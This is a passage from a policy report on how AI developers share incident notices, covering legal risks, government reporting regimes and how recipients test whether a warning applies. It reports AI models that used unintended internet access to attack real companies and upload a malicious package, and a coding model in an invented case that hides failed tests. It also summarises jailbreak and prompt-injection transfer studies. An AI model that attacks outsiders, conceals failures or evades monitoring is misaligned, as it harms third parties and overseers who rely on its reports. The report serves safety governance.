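| A grader that sees the chain of thought by accident | Probably not | Nobody attacked a system or its data |

A lawyer could argue that the Act covers more jailbreaks because a model's refusal to help with weapons is a security control, which a jailbreak defeats. The opposing argument is that the refusal protects the public, while the Act's definition concerns the system and its data. A company with a dangerous jailbreak to report might accept that uncertainty, because staying silent could also carry risks. It would have less reason to accept it when reporting a training error that has harmed nobody.

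Congress could settle the question by adding AI flaws to the Act's definitions, whether or not an attacker is involved. This would help more than extending the current text to 2035, which *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes as the industry's goal. A broader definition would give companies more ways to keep embarrassing failures from regulators, so the protection should cover only the notice and leave the underlying failure open to investigation. A change in US law also would not settle how European competition authorities treat the same exchange.

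### When a notice becomes evidence

The 2015 Act stops lawsuits over sharing information, but it does not protect a company from a claim about the failure itself. Suppose Alder writes to Birch on 3 March that its coding model hides failed tests, but keeps telling customers until May that they can rely on the model's summaries. A customer who loses money in April could ask a court to order Alder to hand over its correspondence. The notice would show that Alder knew about the problem in March.

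Birch also takes on a risk by reading the notice. Before 3 March it could honestly say it had no reason to doubt its own summaries, but afterwards a regulator could ask what it did to check them. A cautious lawyer might advise Birch not to join a centre that sends such notices, or to have its engineers discuss them only by phone. Either precaution would make it harder to prove later that Birch had rechecked its model properly. A better response is to keep a short record of what it tested and why it reached its conclusion, which would help Birch if it had acted reasonably.

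An inquiry by the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, makes the concern more immediate, because demands like the FTC's could easily cover notices sent to or received from competitors. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

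Regulators need such powers because a company that misleads its customers should not be able to hide the evidence in a confidential exchange. One possible compromise, borrowed from aviation, is a rule that stops an agency from using the notice itself as grounds for a penalty but leaves it free to investigate the failure through other records. The company would still be held responsible for the harm, but would not be worse off for having warned others.

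Contracts can block a notice even when no law does. A testing firm may have promised its customers secrecy, and a developer may have accepted similar terms from a supplier. SAFE's draft leaves existing contractual obligations in place, so membership alone would not free a company from a confidentiality clause. Developers that want suppliers to warn others would have to write an exception into their contracts before anything goes wrong.

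### Staff who talk to outsiders

Employees take a personal risk when they share information under unclear company rules. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

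The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company can have good reason to punish a careless disclosure, even to a trusted evaluator, but it can also use a secrecy policy against people who raise unwelcome concerns. An engineer who considered writing to Anthropic or Google about a training error would have even more cause to worry, because those companies, unlike METR, compete with OpenAI.

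Written permission would remove much of that worry. Anthropic gave its staff such permission for METR's investigation of its incidents. A developer could do the same for notices by naming who may send them, listing what they may include without further approval, and setting a deadline for lawyers to object to anything else.

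## Incident reports to governments

A developer that would rather not tell competitors about an incident may still have to report it to a government. The European Union and California already require companies to report certain AI incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. These rules can make a company disclose information it would otherwise keep to itself, but none of them requires the authority to warn other developers.

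### The three sets of rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A Code of Practice gives the details, and companies can sign it as one way to show that they comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. A separate article of the Act covers incident reporting for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), deal only with that article.

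California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a model is powerful enough to be covered at 10^25, so a developer may have to report an incident in Europe but not in California. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can file them too, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

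New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the changes as aligning the law with California's. Incident reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services.

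| | EU Code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Probably much the same as in California, but a reasonable belief is enough |
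| Deadline for the first report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Cause required | Yes, in the final report | No | No |
| What the authority may pass on or publish | No duty to tell other developers; confidentiality rules apply | Reports may go to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies; an anonymised summary each year from 2027 | An annual report on AI safety |

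The EU Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives companies two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms it covers. Each period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

A company's first report to the EU must describe the chain of events, the harm and the company's response. The root cause analysis, which must cover the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed, is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The later deadline avoids the hasty diagnoses that the Frontier Model Forum warned about, but if a company takes four months to resolve an incident, the full analysis may arrive six months after the first report. Until then, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks with what it has learned.

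California requires much less. Under the statute, as published by CounselStack, a report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. A developer can comply fully without identifying a cause that others could look for.

### One faulty test environment under each law

In an invented case, Alder learns on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its models got out of a hacking test run by a supplier, Elm. Elm had mistakenly left the test machine connected to the internet. The model broke into a small online shop and copied its customer records. In its written reasoning, the model treated the shop as part of the test. Nobody was hurt. Another developer, Birch, uses the same test and has noticed no problems.

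If Alder has signed the EU Code, the Code's five-day deadline probably requires it to report by Saturday 6 March. The Code counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and covers the whole life of a model, so Alder cannot leave the incident out just because it happened in a test. It could still argue that a break-in at one small shop was not serious. If Alder has not signed, the Code's deadline does not bind it, but the AI Act still requires it to report serious incidents without undue delay.

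California's SB 53 almost certainly doesn't require Alder to report the incident. It caused no death or injury, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only other trigger is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Alder's model instead broke in through a connection that somebody had left open. If it had also hidden the break-in from Alder's monitors, it would be less clear whether Alder had to report it.

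New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would fall on Thursday 4 March if the incident counts there. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the March amendment aligned some key definitions with California's. If "critical safety incident" now means the same in both states, Alder has no duty to report in either. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 might have covered the case, because it included models acting on their own in ways that showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment therefore made the two states' laws more consistent but excluded many early warnings.

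Birch might never hear about any of this. The AI Office could warn it but does not have to. Under the Code, the first report must include anything that the company recommends the authority do, so Alder could use it to ask the AI Office to contact Elm's other customers. The Code also calls for companies to check news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents of their own, so Birch might read about this one if somebody has published an account.

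Elm could tell Birch directly, as Irregular told OpenAI in July 2026, two days after hearing from Anthropic. But Elm has no duty to report, because these duties fall on developers and Elm only tests models. Alder does have to report, but it may not know who else uses the test, since Elm has the customer list. If Birch's models had also broken into something, Birch would have to send its own report to the AI Office, but the deadline for that report would not start running until Birch checked for a break-in.

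### What the authorities have published

SB 53 requires California to publish an annual, anonymised summary that combines the reports it has reviewed, but only from 1 January 2027. Birch would not learn from a count of three loss-of-control cases, for example, that it should check a network connection. Until the first summary appears, outsiders can learn little about the incidents, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

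The EU Code contains only promises by companies, so it does not require the AI Office to publish reports or totals. It is unclear how many reports the AI Office or California has received. New York's law is not yet in force, so the state's new office has not collected any reports under it.

New York may prove more open. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement that predates the March amendment, promised wider access to incident reports than in California, but not that other developers would receive them. Much will depend on the new office's rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, so some reports may eventually follow a federal format.

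### The Paris Call

Some governments have also promised to share alerts across borders. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, is the only government arrangement described here that explicitly mentions sharing between AI companies.

The list of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies and said the statement was still open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies on 10 November. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation. Both lists included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as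 Mistral and Cohere, which do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

The signatories say they are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. The passage about alerts is weaker, as they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and other signs of serious harm to come, and see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration does not specify who must send an alert, how soon, or what a recipient should do with it. Anthropic could sign it, learn of another incident like the one at Irregular and tell nobody, without clearly breaking its commitments.

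The declaration makes a more definite promise that governments will offer secure and confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. A government could learn through such a channel about a failure that a company had decided not to report. The declaration does not mention passing that information to other companies.

### The US–China channel

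During President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs devotes one sentence to the channel in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on 10 November as a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

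The published terms do not require either government to report any particular kind of incident, and they give companies no role. If OpenAI found a dangerous flaw that Moonshot's models might share, OpenAI would have to tell Washington. Washington would then have to decide to tell Beijing, and Beijing would have to decide to tell Moonshot. Each government might prefer to keep the flaw to itself, since it would reveal a weakness in a rival's models.

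The channel could still be useful in an emergency. If an American model began attacking Chinese hospitals during a test, a quick message could help Beijing recognise the attack as an accident rather than an act of the US government. For a training error or a jailbreak, though, a public post by the developer would reach Moonshot sooner and more reliably.

### Whether governments should relay notices

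The best argument for a government relay is that it doesn't depend on membership. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a sufficiently powerful model in the EU, whether or not the company belongs to the Forum or would join a voluntary exchange such as SAFE. A developer can't refuse to report on the grounds that the information might help its competitors, and in California the attorney general can seek civil penalties if it does, as Brookings notes. An authority that receives reports from several developers can also spot a supplier or a pattern they have in common, even if those developers haven't spoken to each other.

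Delay is the most obvious drawback. Suppose Birch runs 5,000 of Elm's tests a day, and about one run in 23,500 reaches an outside system, the rate Anthropic found in its first search. Birch's models would attack somebody roughly every five days. If Elm warned Birch after two days, Birch's models would make an expected 0.4 attacks before the warning. If Alder used all five days allowed under the EU Code and the AI Office forwarded the report immediately, the expected number would be about one. With a 15-day deadline, it would be about three. Officials would also need time to read and check the report and decide what they could legally disclose.

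Secrecy rules could further delay a warning or stop it. Other developers are not on California's list of bodies that may receive a report, and officials must consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity before sending it to any body on the list. The federal government could pass on information it receives, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. In Europe, the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential business information. The open connection at Elm would be easy to describe without revealing much about Alder, but a fault in its training method would be harder to describe that way.

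Companies may also write less candidly to an authority that can punish them than to another developer. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident does not amount to admitting wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's approach to data breaches, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts remain about how well the principle will hold in practice. A company that fears punishment can meet California's requirements with a few accurate sentences that don't help anyone find the cause. The EU makes this harder by requiring a root cause analysis, though a company can still describe the cause vaguely.

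The reporting triggers are a more basic limit than any of these. The grading errors at Anthropic and OpenAI harmed no identifiable person or system, so none of the three regimes would clearly have required a report. Without a report, a government has nothing to pass on to other developers. Lowering the thresholds would bring in more of these cases, but it would also bring in the trivial reports that the Forum warned about and give companies more reason to avoid investigating small errors thoroughly.

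Governments are therefore better suited to backing up direct notices than to replacing them. A developer should tell its supplier, and the supplier should tell its customers, without waiting for an official. The authority can then look for companies that didn't receive the first messages. It could also require companies to answer, which no voluntary channel can do. The Commission was due to gain enforcement powers in August 2026, including the power to request information. After a report like Alder's, the AI Office could, without naming Alder or Elm, ask every company it supervises whether its outside testers block internet access and when anyone last checked.

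## How a recipient decides whether a notice applies to its own model

The recipient does most of the work, whether a notice comes from a competitor, a supplier or an official. Its staff have to identify the safety claim that the notice calls into question, test the model, and decide whether the claim still holds. If they do this carelessly, the company may become more confident without being any safer.

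### Finding the claim at risk

In the invented example, Alder tells Birch that a grader scored the summaries written by Alder's coding model instead of the test logs. In its safety case, Birch claims that customers can use its model's summaries to choose what to review by hand, because fewer than 1 in 1,000 hides a failed test. The evidence is a sample of summaries that Birch's staff checked before release. The argument also assumes that nothing in training rewarded the model for leaving failures out. Birch may never have written that assumption down, because nobody doubted it. Alder's notice casts doubt on the assumption, but an engineer who searched the safety case for "grader" might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the notice was irrelevant.

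Some safety arguments depend directly on other companies' models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often have no agreed right answer to test an AI system against, so they argue instead that the system is no worse than an existing one. If Birch had argued that its model was no riskier than Alder's, Alder's failure would weaken that argument even if Birch's own graders worked perfectly.

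A recipient can do this work much faster if its safety case is up to date. Lee and colleagues build on earlier proposals for *dynamic safety cases*, which link claims to live measurements and change as new evidence arrives. In their design, one tool adds each new test result to a versioned safety case. Government bodies or accredited auditors use a second tool to check the case, and a registry stores the approved versions. Birch could link its claim to the share of each day's summaries that omit a failed test, and the system could alert staff if that share rose above 1 in 1,000.

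Such a system mostly monitors the company's own model, which limits its use here. In June 2026 it would not have alerted Anthropic to internet access during tests, because Anthropic believed there was none and was not measuring it. Somebody has to add any news of another company's failure to the safety case. The registry might help if each safety case listed its suppliers and assumptions in a standard form. An auditor who heard about a faulty test environment could then search for every safety case that relied on it.

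Lee and colleagues note that when a company builds a product on another developer's model, the developer may update the model without the company having any control over it. The company's evidence may therefore describe a version that is no longer running.

### When the EU Code requires a reassessment

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), another developer's failure can be a reason for a company to reassess its own model. Companies that sign the Code send the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. One of the Code's examples is a serious incident or near miss involving "the model or a similar model".

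A *similar model* is one that the company assumes, based on the information it has, to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and access to tools or other resources. This definition covers competitors' models but leaves out the causes of failures. Models with similar abilities might fail for unrelated reasons, and a much weaker model might have the same training fault as a stronger one. Birch could therefore decide that Alder's model was not similar and overlook a grading error that the two companies shared.

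The accidental grading of chains of thought was probably not a near miss. But the Code also lists developments that suggest for any other reason that the existing risk assessment is materially inaccurate, and a precise diagnosis from a competitor could be one.

Once a company has grounds for an update, it must go through the full process of identifying and analysing risks and deciding whether they are acceptable, though it can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that still hold. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards or restricting or recalling the model, and then assess the risks again. The updated report must include a log of what changed and why. The company only has to finish "within a reasonable amount of time", so it has no fixed deadline to check its own model after learning of someone else's incident. If its own model causes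 a serious incident, it has between two and 15 days to report it.

Companies need a quick first check to decide which notices deserve more work, because a full reassessment after every incident would be impractical. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. If there were ten, and each had one serious incident or near miss every three months, each company would receive 36 notices a year from the other nine. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most model evaluations, so 36 evaluations done one after another would take 720 working days, or nearly three years.

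Developers can prepare for that check. The Code requires each model report to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Birch could write that its justification fails if a grader has rewarded the model for hiding failed tests. A Birch engineer who received Alder's notice would then know which claim to look at, and would not have to persuade a product manager that the notice mattered.

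There is less evidence that companies' own safety frameworks contain such a trigger. METR (2025) published a template framework with sections on updating model reports and the framework itself, but this does not show what any company has adopted. Anthropic did not mention any rule that required its July review. If the review was voluntary, Anthropic deserves credit for it, but other companies cannot be relied on to do the same.

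### How often attacks transfer

If the notice describes an attack, the recipient can estimate, before running any tests, how likely the attack is to work on its own model. The largest body of evidence comes from public competitions on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker gives an AI agent instructions that make it break its rules, often by hiding them in material that the agent reads. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition held by the security company Gray Swan in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

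The organisers then tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that broke the more resistant models tended to work on many others, and models from the same company had similar weaknesses. The organisers saw a risk that different AI systems would fail together. They also found little or no consistent link between a model's general ability and its resistance, so a developer cannot dismiss a notice just because its model is more capable than the sender's.

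Two later studies measured this pattern. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks that had succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on other models 82.5% of the time on average, while many attacks that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reran on 15 models 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in another competition. Only 44 had broken Claude Opus 4.5, but their success rates on the other models ranged from 44% to 81%.

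A notice deserves particular attention when its sender has strong safeguards. If the sender's safeguards are weak, the notice is less likely to apply to a well-protected model, but it still justifies a quick test.

Not all attacks transfer this well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested attacks that a computer optimised on a small model in Alibaba's Qwen family. Attacks tuned to a single task worked 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on a larger Qwen model, and only 1.9% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks designed to work across many tasks worked 7.7% of the time on Gemini. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks, chosen because the attack had already worked on the original model. One likely explanation for the difference is that people write attacks in ordinary language, which any model can follow, while the computer found quirks of one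 model family.

The transfer rate also affects how many attacks a useful notice should include. If Birch tries one attack that has a 44% chance of working on a vulnerable model, it has a 56% chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe. With five such attacks, the chance of missing the problem drops to about 6% if they succeed or fail independently. Attacks that exploit the same weakness probably aren't independent, so five different kinds of attack are better than five versions of one.

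These studies measured whether a symptom transferred between models, but did not establish that the models shared a cause. They also covered only deliberate attacks. None measured how often two developers make the same training mistake or buy the same faulty test, so a recipient has no comparable rate for notices about those problems.

### How far safeguards differ under the same test

A recipient can't assume that its safeguards are about as good as other developers'. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results of FAR.AI's July comparison of four leading models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject, such as biology or cyberattacks. Among 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6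 Sol. Among 500 attacks assembled by an expert, 385 were universal for Grok, 231 for Gemini, and none for the other two.

These differences determine how much testing a recipient needs. A random selection of 50 attacks would miss the problem about 4% of the time if Birch's model were as vulnerable as Grok 4.5, but about 40% of the time if it were as vulnerable as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Birch does not know in advance which one its model resembles, so it should not conclude that its model is unaffected just because 50 attacks fail.

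The totals of zero have limits too, because they come from testing 1,000 random attacks out of the more than 100 million that FAR.AI could have assembled from its collection. If that sample was representative, zero successes would suggest, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 0.3% of the whole set would work, which could still be 300,000 attacks. FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety".

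### Searching for a rare failure

Accidents during tests or training can be much rarer than successful jailbreaks. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one.

The table shows how a clean sample should change a developer's beliefs. It assumes the developer starts out giving equal odds to having the problem at Anthropic's rate and not having it at all.

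| Runs checked, all clean | Chance that the sample would have caught the problem | Remaining probability that the problem exists |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.4% | 49.9% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 40% |
| 30,000 | 72% | 22% |
| 70,000 | 95% | 5% |

Finding no incidents in 1,000 runs lowers the probability that a developer's model has the problem by only one percentage point, because a developer with the problem would nearly always get the same result. Other developers can therefore learn very little from the statement "we reviewed a sample and found no incidents" unless it includes the sample size and the incident rate that the sample could have detected.

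The figure of 70,000 applies when the supply of runs is very large. Anthropic had a fixed set of 141,006, and a random sample of about 55,400 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the six affected runs. Both figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every affected run. Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human judgements and found that the graders missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. If a tool for reading transcripts missed affected runs at the same rate, a developer would need to check about 92,000 runs instead of 70,000.

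Another developer's rate could also be very different from Anthropic's. With only six cases, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 64,000 even if the cases were independent, which they were not, because four came from a single evaluation. A developer that used that evaluation heavily could have many more affected runs, and one that never used Irregular's test environments might have none.

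This clustering makes a well-written notice valuable. Suppose the evaluation with four affected runs accounted for 2,000 of the 141,006 runs (an invented figure). If a notice named that evaluation, a recipient could read all 2,000, or 1.4% of the total, and find those four, but would miss the other two. If the notice also named Irregular, the recipient could find all six but would have more runs to read.

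Looking for the cause is easier still. Every run that uses the faulty setup has an open internet connection, but the model attacks an outsider in very few of them. An engineer can test for the connection in minutes. Anthropic concluded that it should have validated all the routes to the internet before testing began, so the engineer needs to try every machine the model can use, not just the one it starts on. The engineer still needs to check the records afterwards, because the connection test cannot show whether a model has already harmed somebody.

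### When a clean result misleads

A recipient may have the cause but fail to reproduce the symptom. All of Anthropic's affected runs had unintended internet access, but the three models did different things with it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company it was attacking was real and carried on. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, then stopped when it realised the target was real. A developer that looked only for continued attacks on a named company would have missed the other two incidents.

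Testing the wrong version of a model can also hide the problem. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour. A recipient could therefore try to reproduce the incidents with its own public product, see every attempt blocked, and conclude that the notice did not apply. But its testers might be running an unreleased model without similar safeguards on a machine connected to the internet. The recipient has to test the model in the setting where the original failure happened as well as the setting its customers use.

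Developers often block the wording of a known jailbreak without fixing the weakness it exploits. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known ones. They believe the mechanism behind an attack transfers even when the original wording no longer works. If a recipient's model refuses the example in a notice, that may only mean the recipient had already blocked that wording.

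SpaceXAI's Grok models improved unevenly from one version to the next. The expert-assembled attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number of universal jailbreaks in each of the other four subjects. The company may have strengthened its biology safeguards on purpose, or the change may have had another cause. Somebody who retested only the biology attacks would have thought the newer model was much safer than it was.

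For a better test, Birch should run the original example, then new versions that use the same mechanism, and then versions on other subjects. If all of these fail, Birch should check whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. A filter can be a good defence, but the safety case then depends on it, and Birch has to test again whenever it changes or removes the filter.

### Keeping, weakening or withdrawing the claim

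Birch should decide what each possible result would mean before it runs the test. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad result because the product already has customers. Birch claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries hide a failed test. To support that with 95% confidence, it needs to run about 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no hidden failures. The 200 problems in Alder's notice are useful for provoking the behaviour but far too few to support the claim.

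The table gives four possible outcomes.

| What Birch finds | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| The graders read only the test logs, and 3,000 tasks contain no hidden failures | Birch keeps it and records the check |
| A grader read the summaries, but 3,000 tasks contain no hidden failures | Birch limits it to the kinds of task it tested, and repairs the grader |
| Birch no longer has the grading code for the released model | Birch says that it cannot rule out the cause, and relies only on tests of the model |
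| 30 of 3,000 tasks contain a hidden failure | Birch withdraws it, because the rate is about ten times the claimed limit |

In the second case, Birch has the cause without the symptom. It should change the claim even though the model passed every test, because the training rewarded the model for hiding failures, and the model may do so on tasks longer or harder than the 3,000 tested. In the fourth case, Birch should withdraw the claim even if its graders turn out to be sound. The model would then be hiding failures for some other reason, and Birch may have its own diagnosis to send to other developers.

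A developer can sometimes withdraw a claim without withdrawing the product. Birch could tell customers to read the test logs themselves, or have separate software add any missing failures to the summary. Both options would make the product less convenient, which gives the sales team a reason to play down the evidence. The person who decides whether the notice applies should therefore not be responsible for sales of the model.

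A decision to keep the claim should also have an expiry date. Birch's check covers only one model and one set of graders. If Birch trains a new version next month with different graders, the old result is little evidence of whether the new graders contain the same mistake.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In a well-known case from nuclear power, a warning did not reach the people who needed it. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the supply of water that carried heat away from its reactor's cooling system. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then failed to close, so cooling water kept escaping. Mike Derivan, the supervisor on duty, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event started almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania 18 months later.

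The instruments at Davis-Besse misleadingly showed plenty of water, because the level in one of the cooling system's tanks rose while the system's pressure fell. According to BTW Media, the operators interrupted the emergency water supply before they shut off the leak, but the core was not damaged. Devanney says the plant was still building up to full power at the time. Babcock & Wilcox made its reactor, which was nearly identical to the one at Three Mile Island.

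Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned that operators might turn off the emergency water too soon and urged the company to send them clear instructions. The company knew who its customers were, but it sent no new instructions. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open, the operators cut back the emergency water, and much of the core melted.

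The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its first bulletin on 1 April, four days after the accident. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) followed on 5 April with a preliminary timeline of the first 16 hours and six possible failures of people, design and equipment, including the valve. It was a good notice by the standards of this subject because it gave other plants the symptom, a provisional diagnosis and a list of actions. Most of that information would have been just as useful to them in 1977.

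The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. It circulates lessons from events at individual plants and checks that the other plants act on them. Most of the channels that AI developers use do not check whether recipients act on a message.

Even a good system can define relevance too narrowly. In 2002, Davis-Besse staff found severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Department of Energy document, says the NRC tended to focus on specific components in specific reactor designs, and recommends also considering experience from less closely related events. Anthropic's broad search in July 2026 followed the same principle.

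### What carries over from nuclear power

AI developers could copy the follow-up by having an outside body ask each recipient which claim it examined, what test it ran, what it found and what it decided. The answers might fit on one page and need not reveal how the company trains its models. A reviewer could then visit a few companies each year and compare their answers with the underlying records. Without such visits, nobody would know if a company wrote "not applicable" on every notice without checking.

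The 1977 event is also a reason to take harmless failures seriously. The plant escaped damage, but one running at higher power might not have. Similarly, an AI failure that causes no harm in one company's test could cause a great deal of harm in another company's product, so the recipient should judge a notice by what the cause could do in its own systems.

The technical comparison between reactors and AI models is weaker. Owners of nearly identical reactors can find out for certain whether they have the same valve. An AI developer can likewise find out whether it uses the same supplier's test environment, but for a flaw that arises in training it may have only a test with an uncertain result. An improved procedure also stays useful for a long time at a reactor, which runs for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models within months and each replacement can bring the problem back.

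Competition makes inspection harder too. In 1979 most American power companies served their own regions and seldom competed for customers, so they lost little by letting another company's experts examine their procedures. An inspector checking Birch's graders would have to read some of its most valuable code, and Birch would not want that inspector to come from Alder. Inspecting AI developers would require permanent staff who did not work for any developer, with strict limits on what they could take away.

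Nuclear companies also had a strong reason to help their weakest member, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers share some of this incentive, since a disaster involving one company's model could bring strict new rules for everyone. But most notices concern smaller failures, which may just send customers to a competitor.
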